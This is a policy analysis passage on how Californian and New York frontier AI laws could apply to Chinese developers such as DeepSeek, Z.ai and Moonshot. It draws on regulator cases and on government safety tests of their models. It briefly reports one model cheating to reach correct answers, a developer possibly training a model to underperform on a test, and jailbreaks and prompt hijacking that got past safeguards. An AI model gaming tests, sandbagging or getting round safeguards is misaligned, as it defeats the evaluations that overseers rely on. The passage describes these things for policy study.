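The main difference was probably what Korean and European law allowed DeepSeek to do. Korean law allows a company to send personal data abroad if, for example, users consent, so DeepSeek could fix most of the problem by rewriting its privacy policy and turning off one data transfer. European law is stricter and requires either an EU decision that the foreign country protects data adequately, which China doesn't have, or safeguards that provide equivalent protection. A Chinese company can hardly promise such protection when the Chinese authorities can demand its data.

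The two regulators also worked at different speeds. The Italian authority went from its first question to an order in two days. The Korean commission took almost three months, which gave DeepSeek time to make changes and get its app back into the stores. Italy has more people than South Korea, so market size doesn't explain the difference.

### Germany's notice to Apple and Google

A German case supports the explanation about data transfers. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, wrote to DeepSeek on 6 May 2025, telling it to remove its app from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. Like a US state attorney general, Kamp works for a state rather than the national government, although the law she was enforcing is European.

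Kamp could have fined DeepSeek. She chose not to because she could not have enforced the penalty in China, according to *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025). An attorney general in New York or California would face the same difficulty.

Instead, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, as she announced on 27 June (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The companies had to review her notice promptly and decide what to do. Both declined to block the app in their stores, according to her office's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. She planned to file a complaint with them and said that she might take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body if they still refused.

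Apple and Google had some legal grounds for refusing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarizes a critique by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who points out that such a notice doesn't compel a platform to remove anything. He also doubts that the violation Kamp alleged took place, because under the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, a foreign company that collects data directly from users isn't "transferring" it abroad. Christakis would let regulators seek a binding order against an app store only as a last resort, when the company behind the app has no European office and won't cooperate.

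The refusal in Germany suggests that app stores won't drop a popular app just because a regulator says it is illegal. An attorney general's letter about a missing SB 53 report would carry even less weight than Kamp's notice, because no law would require Apple to review it. The refusal doesn't show that app stores would ignore a binding legal requirement, since Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025 when a federal law exposed them to enormous fines.

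### Italy's consumer case

In December 2025, officials from AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, sent DeepSeek's chatbot a greeting. They were investigating whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about hallucinations, false statements that chatbots sometimes present as fact. DeepSeek's only warnings said that its answers were "for reference only", and they appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

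DeepSeek at first seemed to be ignoring Italy's competition authority (AGCM) too. AGCM sent a notice of the investigation on 2 April 2025 and got no response, according to *Formulario impegni* (2025), DeepSeek's filing in the case. AGCM then published the notice in its official bulletin on 16 June, which its rules allow when a company can't be reached. An American attorney general probably couldn't give notice this way.

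In late August DeepSeek asked to see the case file. It was represented by the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher, attended a hearing on 16 September, and offered a set of changes that it revised twice. AGCM (2025) accepted the final version on 16 December. DeepSeek agreed to:

- show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, with similar ones on the registration page and in answers about medical, legal or financial matters;
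- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them by default to anyone with an Italian IP address;
- reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training its models further and giving them access to current information.

DeepSeek also promised in its filing to train its staff in Italian consumer law and to report to Italy's antitrust authority, AGCM, on how it carried out the changes. It had 90 days to make them. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports a 120-day window before possible fines. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the authority in return closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, and did the same for the French developer Mistral and a Turkish chatbot company.

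The warnings and translations cost DeepSeek very little, and any serious developer already tries to reduce hallucinations. But these concessions contradict DeepSeek's claim to the data protection authority in January that it had never entered the Italian market. A company outside that market would hardly need Italian terms of use, and DeepSeek now acknowledged that people in Italy had been able to reach its web chat since November 2023. AGCM called the Italian terms the first country-specific version of DeepSeek's site. The terms are also hard to reconcile with the privacy order, since DeepSeek can't answer an Italian user without processing that person's data.

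According to the case file, DeepSeek told AGCM that it had no offices outside China, which supports the view that an American state would find little DeepSeek property in the United States. DeepSeek also promised to show Italian visitors different terms, confirming that it can treat users differently according to where they are. It would therefore have trouble arguing that it can't tell which of its users are in New York.

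### Companies with subsidiaries abroad

All these cases involve DeepSeek, which has less to lose abroad than ByteDance or Alibaba. Regulators have had more success getting those two to respond.

In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for giving staff in China access to European users' data without adequate protection. TikTok, which ByteDance then still controlled worldwide, appealed. Kamp accused DeepSeek of something similar, but TikTok has an Irish subsidiary and a large European business, so the regulator could expect to collect the fine.

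ByteDance has also responded in court to the two states that now have frontier AI laws. In October 2024 the attorneys general of New York and California led a group of 14 that sued TikTok over harm to young users. TikTok hired American lawyers and asked the courts to dismiss the cases rather than letting the states win by default.

Alibaba negotiated with the European Commission, which had investigated AliExpress, the group's international shopping site, over illegal products and other problems. AliExpress offered to change how it detects those products and checks its sellers, and the Commission made those commitments legally binding in June 2025. These disputes were not about AI safety, but they fit the expectation that Alibaba and ByteDance would appear in court in America.

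### What California and New York could expect

A common view is that Chinese companies comply where they want access to the market and a regulator could credibly shut them out. The Korean and German cases fit this view well. DeepSeek wanted both markets. In Korea, its app was already unavailable in app stores, and DeepSeek had to satisfy the regulator to bring it back. In Germany, DeepSeek refused to change anything, and the app stayed available after the attempt to have it removed failed.

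The Italian consumer case fits less well. AGCM had little prospect of collecting a fine from a company with no office in Europe, and DeepSeek had already withdrawn from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek still hired lawyers and made changes. The simplest explanation is that the changes were easy to make and ended the case without a finding against it. A regulator with little power to enforce a fine may therefore still secure changes if its demands are small.

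On that view, a state would be more likely to get a transparency report than any other document, because the report's seven items are mostly things developers already tell their customers. A frontier AI framework is harder to get because it binds the developer that publishes it. A private Chinese company may well treat New York's demand for its owners' names the way DeepSeek treated the demands about data transfers.

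A developer could also leave. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian stores within a day of receiving the first questions. Leaving a single American state would be harder, because Apple and Google let developers choose the countries where an app is available, but not the states. To avoid New York's law, a developer would have to block New Yorkers inside the app or withdraw it from the whole country. The basic duties alone probably wouldn't make a developer leave, since withdrawing nationwide to avoid a seven-item report would be an overreaction.

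### Safety documents and legal compliance

Chinese developers have had little need to respond to the two American laws so far. New York's isn't in force yet, and the leading Chinese models are probably below California's compute threshold. California therefore probably doesn't require DeepSeek to have a frontier AI framework, so the lack of one wouldn't show that DeepSeek is defying the law.

Searching for documents that mention SB 53 would also miss some compliance. A transparency report doesn't have to cite the law, so a Chinese developer that published a thorough model card on Hugging Face could comply with the basic duty by accident. A framework would be easier to recognize, because it covers much more than an ordinary model card.

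The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives slightly better evidence, because Europe's threshold for its strictest rules is a tenth of the American one. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no Chinese company. However, a company can comply with the act without signing, and Meta refused to sign.

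Chinese developers have made some voluntary safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Google and other developers in promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to explain in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Z.ai is not known to have met the deadline. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were among 17 companies that signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, including promises to test their models for dangers and to be more open about them.

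DeepSeek also published safety tests of its R1 model, with comparisons to American models, in the supplementary material to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the model. This is more than a smaller developer has to include in a transparency report, and it suggests that DeepSeek doesn't object in principle to publishing safety information.

None of these documents would by itself satisfy the duties of a large frontier developer. Each company decides what to test and publish, and no regulator can fine it for breaking a promise made at a summit. Z.ai will probably pass SB 53's revenue test for 2027. If it also trained a frontier model that year, it would have to publish the kind of framework it promised in Seoul, and California could fine it for not following that framework.

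## The complaint that only American companies are bound, and proposals to widen the laws

Critics say that California's and New York's frontier AI laws burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors. This is roughly true today, because no Chinese developer is known to have passed the compute threshold, and a state would struggle to fine some of them if they did. But the burden on American companies is light, so the gap in coverage probably does little harm to competition. It matters more for safety, because Chinese models that are probably far below the threshold now have some of the abilities the laws were meant to address. Most ways of covering those models would also bind more American companies.

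### The complaint

BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by John Eden, a lawyer at the firm, makes the complaint most directly. Eden accepts that the act's wording is broad enough to reach Chinese companies, and names Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu. But he argues that if New Yorkers can use a Chinese model and its developer has no American presence, the attorney general can't make the developer comply, get its records or collect a penalty. American companies would then bear the cost of the act alone, and it would work less as a safety measure than as "a competitive drag on U.S. AI development".

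Eden wrote before the March 2026 amendment, so some of his points no longer apply. He spends a section on the distillation clause, which New York has dropped. He also criticizes testing rules that the amendment replaced with a framework in which developers set their own thresholds. His point about enforcement has, if anything, become stronger, because the 2025 text, as he notes, allowed courts to issue injunctions, while the current act provides only for penalties.

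The complaint fits DeepSeek much better than his own examples, Alibaba and ByteDance. Both have American subsidiaries and a lot to lose, so a state could probably collect penalties from them.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, made a broader version of the complaint when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. According to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*, a Romanian news report, he said China was speeding up while American politicians banned data centers, added state regulations and pushed for federal agencies with the power to approve advanced models. He didn't name either act, and neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

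### How heavy the burden is

The compute threshold also leaves out most American developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of SB 53's requirements apply only above both thresholds, and that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. More models exceed it now, but Cursor is probably still below it, even though its coding models compete with those of much larger American companies. The law separates companies by how much they spend on training, and nearly all of those that spend enormous amounts are currently American.

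Federal export controls are part of the reason the state laws don't reach Chinese developers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* repeats a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to chips. A developer without enough chips can't reach 10^26 operations. The controls also burden Chinese developers far more than a transparency report would.

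The duties are also mostly disclosure, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them. It is hard to see them as a serious burden when Eden himself calls a $1 million fine a rounding error for companies with tens of billions in revenue. If compliance cost such a company much more than that, it could in theory ignore the law and pay the fines.

Eden doesn't mention that engineers in Hangzhou can read OpenAI's published framework and risk summaries, while OpenAI may have nothing comparable from its Chinese competitors. Developers can redact trade secrets, but a rival can still learn something from which risks a company tests for and how it decides that a model is too dangerous.

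California's SB 53 doesn't appear to have held American developers back against their Chinese competitors so far. In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of AI capabilities and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. This lead doesn't rule out that the law slowed American developers, because export controls and tighter defenses against distillation were holding Chinese developers back over the same months.

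A Chinese company that scales up will come under the same wording as every other developer. If Moonshot used five times as much compute on its next model as it probably used on K3, it would be a frontier developer, and its 2026 revenue would probably put it in the upper tier. The laws therefore don't favor Chinese companies on paper, but Eden's point about enforcement is still a good one for any developer that keeps its money and staff out of the United States.

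### Safety tests of Chinese models

The threshold would matter less if models below it were harmless. The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested whether they are.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind leading American models and were easier to misuse, according to PulseAugur's *NIST finds DeepSeek AI models lag US counterparts in performance and security*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight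 months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were close to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and its hacking abilities to those of an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

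GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that required building a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to attack software). It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Public hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent, never succeeded against it. Chinese models evidently differ considerably in safety, so a rule based on nationality would be crude.

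#### Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 together shortly after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets toward a full attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the average ExploitBench score of the leading American models.

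| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network break-in, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was far behind the American models on the most dangerous task, which supports leaving it out of the laws. But it completed the whole break-in in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would be harder to break into.

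#### GLM-5.3

Three weeks after the K3 results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations in April because of its hacking abilities, built 56. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

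Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, in a separate assessment, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks.

GLM-5.3 is a serious problem for a law based on compute. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.2 had built no complete exploits in the government tests. The two sets of tests had different setups, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is hard to dismiss. Judging by what Z.ai has been able to spend on compute, GLM-5.3 is very probably below the threshold. Even if it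 were above, California couldn't have fined Z.ai under SB 53 in 2026, because the company's 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI.

#### How much a lag of a few months helps

In a joint report, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) conclude from GLM-5.3 that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware reports that the overall gap is widening, possibly to as much as nine months. Both claims could be right because they are about different things. GLM-5.3 matched an April model at one dangerous skill, and by August there were better American models.

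The lag is short in either case, which matters more for safety than the direction of the trend. UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, according to The Decoder. If an American company decides a model is too dangerous for general release, somebody may publish the weights of one with similar abilities within a year, and nobody can take those weights back. The UK AISI report on AI trends treats this interval as time for defenders to fix their systems.

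The House report also gives an example of real harm. Attackers broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly using a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. None of DeepSeek's known models is near the threshold.

In an older example from biology, DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 percent, according to *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation. DeepSeek trained R1's base model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. The score suggests that models trained with far fewer operations than the threshold already have some relevant knowledge, though it doesn't show that they could help someone make a virus.

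#### What coverage would have added

Z.ai could have released GLM-5.3 even if both laws had covered it. The seven items in a transparency report don't include a model's hacking ability, and Z.ai's public warning gave people more information than the report would have.

A large developer's framework would have added more, because Z.ai would have had to follow its own rules for dangerous abilities. Incident reports might also have helped.

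Applying the laws to Chinese developers would reveal least about the capabilities of their published models. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without Z.ai's help. Compulsory reports would be most informative about models that a company uses only internally, because CAISI can't download them, but a state's power over a company in China is also weakest in those cases.

### California's review of the definitions

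The California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but it only makes recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The state's register, California Agency Reports, listed no finished report as of August 2026.

The department has to consider that developers should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to check the answer. It must also look at thresholds in federal law and international standards.

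For Chinese models, the aim of letting developers know in advance whether a law covers them conflicts with the aim of letting outsiders check. A developer knows its compute budget before training, but outsiders can't verify the figure. A test based on capabilities would let outsiders measure an open model themselves, but the developer can't know the result until it has trained the model.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, in which companies disclose what they know and government bodies check it. On that view, if the law leaves out a developer, the state loses evidence about its models, even if it could never have fined the developer.

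### A lower compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

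The table applies both thresholds to the earlier estimates. For Composer 2.5, it counts only the operations that Cursor added to the Chinese model the company started from.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 in the main run | Just short | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 × 10^25 (assumed token count) | Yes, if Moonshot used more than 16 trillion tokens | Probably not |
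| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.1 × 10^25 (assumed token count) | Yes, if Alibaba used more than 17.5 trillion tokens | Probably not |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

V4-Pro is only 3 percent short of the European act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and post-training on about a trillion more tokens would close the gap. Under the act's preamble, the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so V4-Pro's full total is probably over the threshold. California and New York could copy that wording whatever threshold they choose, because their own definitions leave unclear whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts.

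A threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore cover the best models of all three Chinese developers, or come very close. It would also bind Cursor, an American company, for Composer. But it would not cover Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model Cursor started from, because Moonshot used only about 5.8 × 10^24 operations on it. This weakens the case for lowering the threshold on the grounds that the present one is unfair to American companies.

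A lower threshold would also become outdated quickly. Critics of SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, argued that a fixed compute threshold might capture routine work while missing smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training, according to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment survey of state bills. V4-Flash is already well below 10^25, and a developer with better methods could match V4-Pro's abilities in a model of that size.

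SB 53 may not support a lower threshold either. It directs the department to aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier" of AI development, and V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier when it came out. As the largest training runs grow, the department could reasonably read that instruction as a reason to raise the threshold.

Some supporters of the law approve of its narrow scope. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clear scope that the two thresholds create, although it says the definition of a frontier model could be better. The legislature also narrowed the bill while writing it, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

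### A test based on what the model can do

Legislators could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This would have covered GLM-5.3, which no plausible compute threshold could separate from GLM-5.2, because their training compute differs by little more than what GLM-5.3's post-training used.

Choosing the test is difficult. Suppose a law covered every model that scored above 30 percent on ExploitBench. K3, with 32 percent, would be covered, and GLM-5.2 would not. But CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent, and the joint report two weeks later gives it 24. If repeated tests of one model can differ by three points, K3 could score above or below the threshold.

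A developer could also train its model to do badly on the chosen test. Scores can be too high as well, since a model can get correct answers by cheating, as Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing. Within a year or two, most new models might exceed any fixed score, so somebody would have to keep replacing the test.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A state office could do the same, using CAISI's results instead of running its own tests. The developer would lose the ability to plan ahead, although a state could reduce that problem by giving it some months to comply after the decision.

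California's legislature has been wary of that kind of discretion. It removed a provision from an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust one of the definitions by regulation.

### Bringing back the distillation clause

New York could restore the clause that counted some distilled models as frontier models, but it would rarely have the evidence to use that clause against a company in China.

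The clause would be easier to use against American companies, because a court can order them to produce their records. Eden warned about this in January, with the example of a start-up that has $30 million in capital and spends $5 million on distillation. He was wrong about the 2025 text, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. But if such a clause were added to the present law, his warning would be right, because the start-up would become a frontier developer and owe the lower tier's duties.

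The House committees want the federal government to address distillation by penalizing companies that extract capabilities from American models without permission. This approach is more promising because the federal government can restrict a foreign company's trade or access to technology, and its evidence can include intelligence that a state prosecutor would never see.

### Duties for American hosts

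American companies that host Chinese models are the easiest to regulate, because a state can find them, sue them and collect from them, but these companies currently have almost no duties under either act.

The most useful duty would be to report incidents, since a host may find an attack in its logs that the developer in China never hears about. A requirement to report the attack within 72 hours would add little work for the host, which would have to investigate it anyway.

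A broader rule could make hosts publish a safety report for any model whose developer hadn't published one. This would be harder to comply with, because a host can test a model but doesn't know what went into its training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company similarly takes on a developer's duties if it builds the developer's model into a product in Europe even though the developer clearly excluded Europe from the release.

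Neither rule would apply to today's Chinese models unless the state also changed the definition of a frontier model. K3 doesn't meet the current definition, so a duty to report incidents involving frontier models wouldn't cover it.

Duties on hosts could also backfire. If the duties were heavy, hosts might drop Chinese models, and customers could then download the weights and run the models themselves, with nobody monitoring the logs. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt companies that can't afford the big American developers' prices. It cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A reporting duty is far milder than a ban, but a small host might still drop a model to avoid it.

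A state would be safest applying such a duty to hosts of models from every country, because a rule for hosts of Chinese models alone would invite the argument that the state was conducting its own foreign policy.

### A required local representative

The European act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies, and answers the Commission's questions. If the developer breaks the law, the representative must resign and tell the Commission why.

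Developers of free, open models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. If V4-Pro were below the 10^25 threshold, DeepSeek wouldn't need a representative for it, while Moonshot would need one for K3 if K3 used more than 16 trillion tokens. The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model isn't free and open if large users need a separate commercial licence, and the House report says that some newer Chinese licences require large users to get one.

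New York or California could require every large frontier developer to name an agent in the state who accepts legal papers. The state could then serve a complaint without waiting months for China's Ministry of Justice to deliver it. It might also be able to require the company to accept its courts' jurisdiction. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which companies that register to do business there consent to being sued there.

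Requiring developers to appoint a local agent would cost very little, but it would work only on companies willing to comply. DeepSeek appointed an agent in South Korea, where it wanted to keep its app in the stores, but had no European representative when Italy's regulator looked for one. A state that has no way to block the service should expect the same outcome as Italy.

### Who could make the changes

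Most of these changes need new legislation. California's Department of Technology can propose new definitions, but its review doesn't cover duties for hosts or representatives. New York's AI office can make rules, but it couldn't use them to lower the compute threshold.

Other states may set the pattern instead. Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in mid-2026, based on California's and New York's but with additional requirements, according to KPMG (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. As more states adopt the same definitions, it becomes harder for any one of them to change its own without losing the advantage of a common standard.

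#### Federal powers over foreign technology

The federal government, unlike any state, can restrict a technology because it comes from China. Under rules in force since 2021, the Commerce Department can ban transactions in information technology from countries it classifies as foreign adversaries. It used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese software in connected cars in 2025.

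That power may not cover open weights. The statute behind it exempts the exchange of "informational materials", and TikTok relied on that exemption to defeat a ban in court in 2020. A host could argue that freely downloadable weights are also informational materials. Congress could remove the doubt with a specific law, as it later did for TikTok.

Federal action so far has mostly concerned the government's own computers. An order made public in October 2026 bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contracts, and to remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a national program to build American open models, because companies choose Chinese ones largely for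 their price. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

*Red Lines* makes a smaller proposal that would fill more of the gap in the state laws. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI already does much of this work, but more slowly. Its testers don't need the developer's cooperation if the weights are public, and the assessments would cover models trained with any amount of compute.

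These measures could reduce the use of Chinese models before any state changes its law. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of what it called geopolitical risk.
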